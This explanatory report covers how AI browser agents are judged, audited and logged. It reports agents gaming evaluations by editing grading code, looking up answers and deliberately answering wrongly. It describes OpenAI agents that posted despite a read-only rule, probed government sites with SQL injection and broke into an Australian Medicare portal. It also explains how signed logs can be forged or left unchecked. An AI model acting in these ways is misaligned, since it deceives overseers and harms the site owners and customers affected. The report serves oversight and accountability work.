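Y is the lead in the labelled sample, Z is the judge's lead over all tasks, and z is the judge's lead in the sample. The weight β reflects how well the judge's differences track the labelled ones. Suppose people find a lead of 12 points in the sample, while the judge finds 9 points there and 6 over all tasks. The sample probably contains too many tasks that suit the leading agent, so the estimate should be lower than 12. With β = 0.5, it is 12 + 0.5 × (6 − 9) = 10.5 points.

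With 50 labelled task pairs, this method reduced the mean squared error by 17–37% compared with using the sample alone. It doesn't show which labels to trust, though. Over all 300 tasks, Claude led by 10.67 points according to the experts' labels, but by only 0.67 according to the benchmarks' own automatic scores.

### What one company learned from its own judge

*Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes the judge that Browser Use built to compare models on 100 difficult tasks. The judge used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and returned only true or false. Staff labelled 200 runs by hand, and the judge agreed with their labels on 87% of the runs.

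This figure comes from Browser Use, which sells one of the agents being judged. In a separate account of its evaluation system, the company says it tried many judge designs and aligned them against 200 hand-labelled runs. If the figure comes from the same 200 runs, agreement would probably be lower on new ones. Yue also says the judge and the staff differed "only on partial successes and technicalities", but partial successes include a cancellation that stops one button short of the end.

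In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic reports less reassuring results from later work at Browser Use, which had 11 models judge 104 finished runs. The measured success rate ranged from 62.5% with the strictest judge to 83.7% with the most lenient. The judges were unanimous on 57 runs and split on the other 47.

In one of those runs, the agent's task was to open a recommended space on a website and report how many followers a top contributor had. The recommendations required a login, so the agent chose a public space and correctly reported 227 followers. The judges all had the same facts, but five passed the run and six failed it because they disagreed about whether a substitute space counted.

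Yue had defended true-or-false verdicts because models give middling scores to good and bad runs alike. Browser Use has since switched to scoring each run from 0 to 100. When the company varied a setting that should not have mattered, the pass rate moved by 20 points while the average score moved by half a point. That is a good reason to use scores when ranking agents, but a score is less useful to the streaming customer, who needs to know whether her subscription was cancelled.

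The newer judge is an agent that can search the whole record. This helps it catch an early error that spoils an otherwise tidy run. For example, an agent looking for listings under $2,000 set the filter to $20,000 at step 34. Browser Use runs the judge three times and takes the median score. If the judge notices the wrong filter only once and gives scores of 10, 96 and 98, the median is 96, which does not reflect the error. Zunic accepts this drawback and says the method makes the judge "consistent, not correct". An auditor investigating a single complaint should instead read the outlying verdict first.

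### Reviewing the log as well as the result

All these judges reduce a run to a verdict or a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also study what the agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader assessed it. They collected cases in which the score alone misled people:

| What reviewers found in the logs | What the score concealed |
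|---|---|
| Web agents opened the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face | The agent could look up the answers |
| Agents changed the evaluation code to report success | The agent had not done the task |
| OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly | A low score might not reflect low ability |
| Customer-service agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount | Some failures were much costlier than others |
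| Web agents broke policies on when to ask the user | The agent had acted without the required input |

Reviewers can also use logs to find an agent's recurring weaknesses. *BrowserArena* collected human feedback on individual steps of browser runs and identified three common sources of trouble: captchas, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address.

#### An airline benchmark with faulty tasks

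Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers under a written policy. They tested 13 models and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the stronger agents did worse. They then used a model to judge whether each answer should have passed, and checked the questions by hand.

They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

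The success rate doubled mostly because removing 25 of the 50 tasks halved the denominator. The original rate corresponds to about 10.4 of 50 tasks and the new one to 10 of 25, so the agents had been failing almost all the removed tasks. The search for faulty tasks began with ones that agents failed, so this is unsurprising, and the search was unlikely to find faulty tasks that agents passed too easily. If the 25 errors are real, the old score was still much too low, and nobody could have learned this from the score alone.

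The logs also showed how easily simulated customers could persuade an agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but the customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo about four times as often. Only 13 tasks tested this, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

#### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should build better benchmarks, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

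Another objection is that only results matter in the real world, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. The reply is that an evaluation has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeded through a shortcut or a dangerous step may not succeed again. This seems right for testing. In the disputed cancellation, the customer mostly cares about the result, but the route matters if the agent also changed something she hadn't asked it to change.

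The most serious objection is that models will have to read most of the logs, and those models need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specified behaviour is easier than carrying out a long task. That is plausible, but a correct result can make a reviewer less careful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites research by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct. Log review by a model is therefore useful for finding problems, but it can't reliably show that a run had none.

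#### A procedure for reviewing many runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps. An operator worried about failed cancellations might apply them as follows:

1. **Choose what to test.** The operator might look for runs in which the agent reported success without reaching a confirmation page. If the aim is to find rare, harmful cases, it should accept some false alarms, because people can check those by hand. An estimate of how common the problem is needs both kinds of error under control.
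2. **Check that the record contains what the question requires.** This includes the customer's instructions, the tools the agent had and the pages it received. The judge's own instructions and verdict belong in the log too.
3. **Write precise criteria and test them against human labels.** Reviewers begin with a broad question, read examples and narrow it down. They then compare the model's labels with people's on runs that they did not use to write the criteria.
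4. **Compare the labels with the outcomes.** If 90% of the runs that reached a confirmation page succeeded and 60% of the others did, the ratio is 1.5. This alone wouldn't show that reaching the page caused the success, because the easier websites may also be the ones with clear confirmation pages.

The third step would have resolved the main doubt about Browser Use's 87%, and reviews often fail at the second. Zunic found that when software shortened a record to fit the judge's limits, the judge could no longer tell true claims from invented ones and began to reject correct answers.

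Outsiders need the logs to carry out any of these steps. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them with each new model, using redaction and restricted access where the contents are private, but this isn't yet normal practice. Browser Use notes that when OpenAI published a score on Xue and colleagues' benchmark, it did not release the judge, the harness or the results for individual tasks, so nobody else could check the score.

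## What could outside investigators establish from public records in 2026?

In 2026, investigators without access to any operator's logs could establish which websites a large number of AI agents had contacted and when, and often what the agents were looking for. Sometimes they could also make a good case for which company ran the agents. They could not establish why the agents acted as they did, or rule out more serious activity that the public records did not capture.

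Most of this work concerned agents that OpenAI had assigned to answer difficult research questions using the web. OpenAI let them read websites but forbade them to post anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, which relays reporting by Reuters. Between May and July the agents posted anyway, leaving notes for one another on old wikis and abandoned sites. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had traded answers on one of these, a German wiki called DseWiki, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. Volunteers began searching for other traces within hours, according to Axios's *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

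### A browser that neither side controls

People found traces of agents' activity on urlquery.net, among other places. Urlquery is a free service for checking suspicious links. A user submits a link, urlquery opens it in a browser on its own computers, and anyone can then read the report. The report includes the page's title, an image of the page and the web addresses the browser contacted (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). Agents with restricted web access had urlquery open pages for them, and their scans often left public reports.

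Such a report is more independent than an agent's own log because a service with no stake in the agent's task ran the browser, wrote the record and stored it. The agent's operator can't edit the report, and its list of addresses comes from a browser that loaded the page.

Some of the report's contents may still come from the agent. Agents submitted pages containing their own code, which could write text into the page title. In one scan involving Australian prescription data, the agent's program calculated averages from a spreadsheet and displayed them on the page and in its title. urlquery recorded the title correctly, but a bug in that program would have put a wrong average into a genuine record.

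The reports also exist only because the agents went through an outside service, urlquery. An agent cancelling a streaming subscription would normally open the site in its operator's browser and leave no record on urlquery. Public scans therefore can't show how common such behaviour was among all of OpenAI's runs, and they wouldn't help a customer whom the streaming site charged again.

### Thirty thousand scans

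*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) was a project of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that investigates the behaviour of AI systems. On 23 September, the researchers released about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They linked activity by target, method and timing, and their chart of daily scans separates higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence.

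| Date | What the agents appeared to want | How far the researchers could take it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Theme-park statistics and Thai government data | Weaker evidence, possibly from different agents |
| 6 March 2026 | Thai drug-enforcement statistics | Earliest case they firmly describe as agent activity |
| From mid-April | Data from many of the same sources as the DseWiki agents | Thousands of requests with a shared technique |
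| 25–26 May | Material from the University of New Mexico's digital library | Attempted hack, not tied to the DseWiki agents |
| 28 May | US education data from Data USA | Attempted hack, tied to the DseWiki agents |
| 20–21 June | Prescription data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) | Attempted hack, tied to the DseWiki agents |
| Up to 16 September | Similar searches | Agents may still have been using the service |

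A person with a simple script could have run the November scans. The March case looks much more like an agent, because whoever sent the requests tried three increasingly elaborate methods. A script would more likely have repeated the method that failed.

The three attempted hacks were small. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports seven probes of the university and 12 of Data USA. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the attempts succeeded, but note that the agents could have used private scans or a route other than urlquery.

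They also suggest that the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, since the scans show simple look-ups in November and attempted hacks by May. They say the evidence doesn't prove this, and it is far from doing so. The same pattern could appear if OpenAI gave later agents harder questions, or if the November scans came from someone else.

### What a Portuguese web archive preserved

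A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch and save a page at a user's request. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes school statistics. That is over six times the number of scans in the whole urlquery dataset. Any estimate of the scale therefore depends heavily on which third party's records investigators search.

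The archive's entries carry times to the second, which OpenAI's own transcripts of the Hugging Face attack lacked, so the researchers could reconstruct a short sequence. The agents first sent a series of requests with odd values in the field for the state. Without the agents' reasoning, the researchers couldn't tell what these requests were for. Within 40 seconds of starting the series, the agents tried a basic SQL injection, which means adding text to a request in the hope that the site's database will treat it as a command. The injection failed, and a department spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services.

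Investigators could tell much more clearly what the agents were looking for. One question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-search questions from Google, is which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. The archived requests contain the site's codes for that school year, that kind of bullying and those four states. It is hard to think of a reason for sending so many of these requests other than to answer that question.

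In the same archive, Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, made on 28 May and 9 June, about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those OpenAI's agents used around the same time, but the researchers do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

The investigators found no case in either dataset in which agents obtained non-public information. OpenAI's account agrees where the two overlap. According to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026), which relays the New York Times, OpenAI confirmed its agents visited Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and said they had read only public material. OpenAI was still investigating the Education Department case.

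### Whose agents were they?

Attribution is the weakest part of these investigations. urlquery and Arquivo.pt recorded what someone asked them to open, but the public reports don't identify the operator behind the request, so investigators had to infer who it was from other clues.

| Clue | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | Requests that match a DeepSearchQA question | Any company can test its agents on a public benchmark |
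| The same methods | Detours through urlquery or Arquivo.pt | Agents from different companies can find the same detour |
| The same names or strings of text | Matching usernames on several wikis | Another agent could copy them from a public page |
| A label in the request | A tag beginning with "oai" | The sender chooses the label |
| A network address | Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses | Azure has many other customers |
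| Activity that stops together | urlquery requests that collapsed on the same day as the DseWiki posts | The two could have stopped together by chance |
| The operator's confirmation | OpenAI on the DseWiki agents | It covers only what the operator has checked and chosen to disclose |

The simultaneous collapse in traffic is probably the best evidence available without OpenAI's help. A public benchmark could lead two companies' agents to look up the same statistics, but it wouldn't explain why they would stop on the same day. Together with the shared targets and methods, the collapse makes it likely that a single operator was behind much of the spring traffic.

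The "oai" tag looks like the most direct clue. It appeared in more than 10,000 of the Education Department requests, or roughly one in twenty, and 99.6% of those used parameters from the DeepSearchQA question. The tag may well stand for OpenAI, but a case from October is a good reason not to rely on a label.

Between 28 September and 8 October, another group of agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a mapping service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traces the agents through public urlquery reports to the cloud platform of Tencent, an Alibaba rival. A preliminary version of the findings, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, counted 211 scans labelled "claude", the name of Anthropic's model. The researchers think the agents probably misidentified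 their own model.

The researchers' best evidence for Tencent's cloud came from a different service, where the agents' programs sent their results to online inboxes. Anyone can look up the network address from which each inbox was created. Of the 16 inboxes the researchers could read, 15 were created from Tencent Cloud, and the other seemed to belong to a person in Iraq. One request reached an inbox one second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public, so only the system that created the inbox could have had the address.

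This links the agents' code to a machine on Tencent Cloud much more reliably than a label could, but Tencent rents such machines to other companies. The further claim that the agents ran on Tencent's own Hunyuan models rests partly on the name of a proxy server, "hysandbox-ats", and whoever runs a proxy can give it any name.

Eicher and colleagues also exchanged messages with some of the agents while they were running. On 7 October, one replied that it was working in a restricted "Tencent hysandbox". The researchers had published a preliminary report three days earlier and had seen signs that the agents knew of it, so the agent may have been repeating what it had read about itself.

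In other cases, investigators have established even less. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of cases on the lab's website, includes a volunteer's 14 October post about searches for historical newspapers through urlquery, across five archives. The volunteer describes the searches as a possible new task for agents and lists the model and operator as unknown. A 4 October post covers attempts to answer a benchmark question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The model and operator are unknown there too.

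Another post on the list, also from 14 October, names MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past bot checks during benchmark runs, so investigators can't assume that every agent behaving this way belongs to OpenAI. A signed receipt from the website to an identified agent would remove much of the guesswork, but the sites in these cases had no such arrangement with the agents.

### Private accounts and erased records

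Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, spent 48 hours examining public records of agent activity between March and September 2026 and published their results on 1 October. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the agents targeted 55 sites, including the FBI's crime data explorer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

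The figure of 55 covers very different kinds of contact. At Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, agents requested configuration files that could have revealed non-public information, but the investigators found no evidence that the agents obtained any. At the AIHW, agents received data from a pre-production system, where staff prepare pages before publishing them. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all of that data was also public. They count this as successful access, while the Transluce study found no successful hack of the same institute. Both can be true, because an agent can reach a poorly hidden server without breaking into it.

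More importantly, Majid and colleagues concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. The agents had set up temporary e-mail inboxes and private urlquery accounts, and some records were erased or inaccessible as a result. The conclusion seems right, and more time would not have changed it much, since a search of public reports cannot find private ones. urlquery may still have the private scans, which could fill part of the gap.

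On 21 June, an agent asked on DseWiki for exact Australian prescription figures. A wiki administrator, not an agent, later deleted the message. Investigators can still cite it only because someone had preserved a copy.

Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times that the agents were possibly using these tools on purpose "to cover their tracks". But her firm could not establish whether the agents intended to hide anything or were only working around the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The article's headline goes well beyond that finding. Temporary inboxes make it quick to register for an account and commonly delete their contents automatically, so an agent that was not trying to hide anything could have left the same gaps.

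The agents' reasoning would be better evidence of intent, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, pointed out that OpenAI has the main access to that reasoning and that the targeted sites hold some records of their own.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing the activity and notifying organisations when it found possible effects on their systems. It said most of the activity involved "routine research tasks", which fits the public records of the agents' searches. After a separate study found that agents had accessed a United Nations trade-data site more than 16,000 times, an OpenAI spokesperson said the full review could take months, according to Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026). OpenAI also described most cases so far as minor, with little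 or no verifiable effect on the sites, but outsiders cannot check this from scans.

### The intrusion that public scans missed

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a portal that publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. On 18 June, two days before agents began probing the AIHW, an OpenAI model got into the infrastructure behind the portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the model opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the model had not accessed individual medical data.

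The portal is not among the three hacking targets in Transluce's study of 23 September, which found no evidence that any hack had succeeded. Someone who read only that study would have learned about the failed attempt on one Australian health site but not the successful intrusion into another. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on the day the study came out, and the researchers could say only that his announcement probably overlapped with their AIHW case.

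The most important facts about the breach came from OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI knew the agent's task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. It could also see that the agent had first failed to get the figures by the normal route. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could examine the server for files the agent had opened or written. A urlquery report would have contained little of this even if the agent had used the service.

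Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and told Services Australia. The main dates come from TechRadar. Some of the later steps are less certain because they come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a small blog that relays the Guardian's reporting.

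| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers it | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
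| 23 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* calls the gap between discovery and disclosure the most significant delay. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, that gap was 30 days, and the intrusion had already gone unnoticed for 54 days. The 30 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew by then, and it has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But an earlier e-mail could not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody had looked at the relevant run.

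Websites can also delete evidence during delays like these. A site that keeps server logs for 90 days would have deleted those from 18 June before the agency asked OpenAI for details. The operator's records would then be the only detailed account left, and the site could not check them against its own logs.

The list of affected Australian services also grew as OpenAI disclosed more. OpenAI described agents using a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and retrieving configuration information and aggregate survey statistics from a health reporting system in Victoria. It said the agents had accessed no individual medical or criminal records in those two cases. It later added a wildfire-history service, where a model had inferred details of the database that were not meant to be public. Each agency can compare these statements with its own logs, if it still has them, but it needs OpenAI's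 records to learn what the agent was doing before and after it reached the site. In its first e-mail to Services Australia, OpenAI offered "supporting evidence as available", which left OpenAI to decide how much the agency would see.

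## What do hash chains and signatures add to a browser log?

A hash chain lets a reader detect some later changes to a log, and a signature lets her check which key approved it. But an operator who holds both the log and the key can rewrite everything and sign it again. The protection is much stronger once someone outside the operator's control has a hash of the log. This matters most when the operator's log is the only detailed account left, as could have been the case after the Medicare intrusion.

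The new tools for AI agents mostly combine older techniques. In the early 1990s, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking time-stamped documents by their hashes, so that nobody could backdate one without breaking the links. Later that decade, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and also Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked on logs whose older entries stay protected after an intruder takes over the computer. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used trees of hashes to quickly check single entries in very large logs.

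### How Conduit chains its log

Conduit is Ben Stone's browser library, and AIVS (Agentic Integrity Verification Standard) is his specification for the evidence it exports. Despite its name, AIVS is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. Stone submitted it by himself, and the September 2026 version expires in March 2027. W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, a forum at the web standards body, intends to use version 1.0 as a starting point for discussion, so the format may still change.

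Conduit writes one row for each action. Suppose the session in which the agent cancelled the streaming subscription had three:

| Row | Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Time | Row hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browser.navigate | Address of the account page | Page title | t₁ | h₁ |
| 2 | browser.click | "Cancel subscription" button | Click succeeded | t₂ | h₂ |
| 3 | browser.extract | Text of the page | "Your subscription has been cancelled" | t₃ | h₃ |

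AIVS computes each row's hash from seven fields: the row number, the session's identifier, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost in cents, the time and the hash of the row before. With s for the session, the three hashes are

h₁ = SHA256(1, s, "tool_call", "browser.navigate", 0, t₁, "")

h₂ = SHA256(2, s, "tool_call", "browser.click", 0, t₂, h₁)

h₃ = SHA256(3, s, "tool_call", "browser.extract", 0, t₃, h₂)

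The first row has no row before it, so its last field is empty. The software puts the fields in a fixed order and format before hashing them, because even an extra space would change the hash.

It then joins the row hashes end to end and hashes the result to get the chain hash, C = SHA256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃). It signs C with the operator's private key using Ed25519, a common signature method. The exported bundle contains the log, the signature file (with C and the signature), the public key, a file of session details and a verification script.

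The draft describes verification in two parts:

1. The script goes through the rows in order, recomputes each hash from the seven fields and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, it reports the row and fails.
2. If it can, the script reads C, the signature and the public key from the bundle and checks that the signature is valid for C.

These steps never compare the signed C with the rows. Someone could change the click's time, recompute h₂ and h₃, and leave the old signature file in place. The first part would pass because the new log is consistent, and the second would pass because the old signature is still valid for the old C. Adding a step that recomputes C from the rows and compares it with the signed value would fix this. A real verifier may already do this, but a developer who follows the draft exactly would leave it out.

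### Which changes are caught?

The table assumes that the person making the change doesn't have the private key.

| Change | Row check alone | Row check, plus C recomputed and compared |
|---|---|---|
| Change the time of the click | Caught at row 2 | Caught |
| Delete row 2 | Caught at row 3 | Caught |
| Swap rows 2 and 3 | Caught | Caught |
| Delete row 3 | Missed | Caught |
| Change the time of the click, then recompute h₂ and h₃ | Missed | Caught |
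| Change the address in row 1 | Missed | Missed |
| Change "pending" to "cancelled" in row 3 | Missed | Missed |
| Remove an error message from row 2 | Missed | Missed |

The row check detects the deletion of row 2, because h₃ depends on h₂, but not the deletion of row 3, because no later row depends on h₃. Stone lists deletion among the changes that the chain reveals, but detecting deletion of the last row requires the extra comparison. The last row is also tempting to remove, because it often records the error that stopped the agent.

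Anyone can recompute the hashes, because SHA256 needs no secret. The row check therefore detects accidental changes and careless edits, but not an edit by someone who also recomputes the hashes from that row onward.

### The address isn't in the hash

Verification doesn't detect the last three changes in the table because the seven fields don't include inputs, outputs or errors. If someone replaces the streaming site's address in row 1 with another site's, the seven fields, h₁ and C all stay the same, so the signature is still valid. The reader would then see the draft's example output, "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified."

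For the cancellation, a valid chain would show that the agent visited a page, clicked something and read some text, in that order. The customer and the streaming site are unlikely to dispute that, but they would want to know whether the agent clicked "Cancel subscription" or "Keep my plan", and what the page displayed afterwards.

Stone explains in the draft that the exclusion lets the software shorten long outputs and hide passwords without breaking the chain. This isn't a very good reason, because the software could do both before it computes the hash, and the draft already requires it to hide passwords by then.

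An operator might also have to delete personal data months later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that allows this by storing the full contents of each event separately and putting only a hash of them in the chained record. The chain still verifies after the operator deletes the contents, but altered contents no longer match the hash. However, a plain hash can reveal a short value, such as a date of birth, to anyone who hashes every possible date.

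#### A different claim in the README

According to Conduit's README and the description of its published package (version 0.2.1), a change to "any input, any output, any timestamp" breaks the chain. This claim conflicts with the draft, which names Conduit's audit.py as its reference implementation. Either the code hashes more than the draft requires, or the README overstates which changes break the chain.

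A Conduit user can test this in a few minutes by exporting a session, changing the address in one row and running the verifier. If the session still passes, the README is wrong about that version. The result matters to customers because the README recommends Conduit for proving that an agent filled in a form with specific values, and those values are inputs.

The claims about JavaScript have the same problem. Conduit saves the full source of any script the agent runs on a page, and Stone writes in the draft that this gives "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran". But the draft puts the source and its hash among the inputs, so someone could replace both without breaking the chain.

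The log may also lack information the reader needs. The reference implementation cuts outputs off at 2,000 characters, so a confirmation near the end of a long page would be lost. It also hides the value of any input whose name contains a word such as "password", "token" or "key". If the action for pressing a keyboard key names its input "key", the log won't show which key the agent pressed.

Stone's draft also includes AIVS-Micro, a short signed statement about one page. The signature covers the page's address, a hash of its DOM and the time. An operator could make one for the confirmation page and save the DOM with it. This would be better evidence on the disputed points than the full log, though it wouldn't record the click.

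### Who can rebuild the whole log?

AIVS and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a similar Internet-Draft, both make the signature optional. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the log can change a row, recompute every hash after it and produce a chain that still verifies.

The script may not fully check even a signed bundle. Python's standard library has no function for Ed25519, so the script skips the signature unless the reader has installed another package. It displays a notice but still exits with the success code. Another logging package, waxseal, uses a separate exit code for entries it can't verify. This is safer because a program that reads only the exit code can distinguish a skipped check from a successful one.

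Because the key in an AIVS bundle is self-asserted, a forger can also create a new key pair, sign the altered log and put the new public key in the bundle. The customer could detect this only if she had got the operator's public key another way, for instance from the operator's website before the dispute. She should also get the verification script elsewhere, since a forger could replace the bundled one with a script that always reports success. Stone distributes a separate verifier, though he offers it mainly to companies that forbid running bundled scripts.

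The operator doesn't need a new key, because it has the real one. The developers of hark, a recorder for AI agents, write, "An operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator." This is right if the operator has the only copy of everything. But if the customer received the signed C on the day of the cancellation, and the operator later produces a different signed log for the same session, she can prove that it signed both versions. The operator can then no longer claim that she invented the first one.

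#### What Stone concedes

In April 2026, Stone strengthened the draft's warning about invented actions, adding that the bundles are "only as trustworthy as the logging infrastructure that produces them". He also acknowledges that the operator supplies the times and that a signer could later claim someone stole the key. He recommends a separate recorder, outside timestamps and a registry of keys.

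These warnings are right, but they are hard to reconcile with Conduit's README. Stone's company runs SwarmSync, a marketplace where agents hire other agents, and the README describes the proof bundle as the way a buyer knows the work took place and as the trigger for payment. The seller's agent produces the log and gets paid because of it, so the seller has a motive to log actions that never happened, and the chain can't detect them.

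### A recorder that the agent can't reach

The first fix is to separate the recorder from the agent. Conduit keeps its private key and log database in a folder in the user's home directory. Other users of the computer can't read the key file, but any program running under the user's account can. The README suggests connecting Conduit to Claude Code, a coding assistant that can run commands. Unless the user restricts those commands, the assistant could rewrite the log and sign it with the genuine key.

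Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose keeping both the log store and the signing key outside the tools that the agent can call. They work at JFrog, a software company, and designed the system mainly for agents that write code. It works in four steps:

1. A recorder collects events from the harness, reads the harness's transcript, or sits between the agent and its tools and records what passes through.
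2. When the task ends, the recorder uploads the session logs to a registry.
3. It signs a statement that contains a hash of each log, the outcome, the harness and model, the start and end times, and the name of an accountable person.
4. Before anyone uses the outcome, a separate program checks the signature and every log's hash. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the program blocks the outcome.

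For code, the outcome is a particular change to a program. Kainan and Hershman also describe a version for customer support, in which the outcome is a ticket number. The cancellation would fit this version well, but the operator can leave out the session log if it contains another company's product secrets. The customer might then receive a signed statement that the agent completed the task, with no log to check it against.

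The value of a signed log as evidence depends heavily on how the recorder collects events. If the recorder signs a transcript that the agent can edit, like those that agents altered during the Hugging Face attack, it signs the agent's edits too. A recorder that sits between the agent and its tools would log the real command, but it would miss anything the agent does by another route. hark's developers try to prevent this by letting the agent reach the network only through the recorder.

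A separate recorder improves integrity by making it harder for the agent to tamper with the log. It also improves accuracy, because the agent no longer writes the entries, and attribution, because the statement names the model, the harness and the person responsible. But the operator still runs the recorder and could change what it records. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from running them, so there is no evidence yet of how often such a recorder would fail to record something.

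A recorder can also limit the damage from a stolen key. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, it derives a new secret for each entry from the previous one, then erases the old one. The derivation can't be reversed, so an intruder who steals the current secret can't forge earlier entries. AIVS signs with one lasting key, so a thief could sign altered versions of any earlier log. An operator who kept a copy of the first secret could still forge entries under Schneier and Kelsey's design.

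### A time from outside

If someone renewed the subscription on the day the agent cancelled it, the dispute may depend on which happened first. But the times in an AIVS log come from the operator's clock, and the operator can set that clock or edit the times before signing the log.

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a timestamp from a third party. The operator sends the log's hash, but not the log itself, to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs both and returns the result. If the timestamp is 14:05, the log existed by 14:05, so the operator can't have written it a month later when a customer complained.

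The stamp gives only the latest time the log could have been written. The operator could have written it in the morning, before the agent did anything. To rule that out, the log would have to begin with something the operator couldn't have known earlier, such as a random number the customer sends with her request.

An operator could also get stamps for two different logs at 14:05, one with a successful cancellation and one without, and later produce whichever suits it. A timestamp therefore improves integrity and the accuracy of the times, but not completeness. It also doesn't protect important fields that the hash leaves out. With an AIVS log, someone could change the address in row 1 after the authority had stamped C, and the stamp would still match.

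### A witness that keeps the count

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that keeps a fingerprint of the log. The open-source package halo-record, written by Brian Kuan, periodically sends a witness the number of records and the hash of the latest one, but never the records themselves.

Suppose the three-row log were a halo-record log. The witness would store the pair (3, h₃). If the operator later deleted row 2 and rebuilt the chain, the log would have only two rows. If the operator instead changed the time of the click and recomputed the hashes, the log would still have three rows, but the last hash would no longer be h₃. If the log had since grown to 50 rows, the reader would check that the third row's hash was still h₃.

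halo-record also avoids the gap in AIVS, because its hash covers the whole record apart from the hash itself. Raw inputs don't enter the record, however. The package saves a hash of them and a summary without the parts it recognises as secret. A reviewer could check an address against its hash if the operator disclosed the address, but she might not be able to read it from the log.

The package's page describes it as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is true only with an outside witness. Without one, according to the same page, an operator can "delete the bad day" and rebuild the chain. Kuan acknowledged this too when he introduced the package in a *Show HN* post in July 2026, where he called a witness outside the vendor his next step. He suggests deleting a line from the log to check that the report detects it, but this tests only for an editor who doesn't recompute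 the hashes.

A witness shows that nobody has removed a record since the witness last received the count. Kuan also says that it proves completeness, which is too strong. The witness can't detect that a record is missing if the recorder never wrote it or the operator deleted it before sending the next count. An operator that sent the count once a day could delete the record of a failed cancellation at any time before that day's count.

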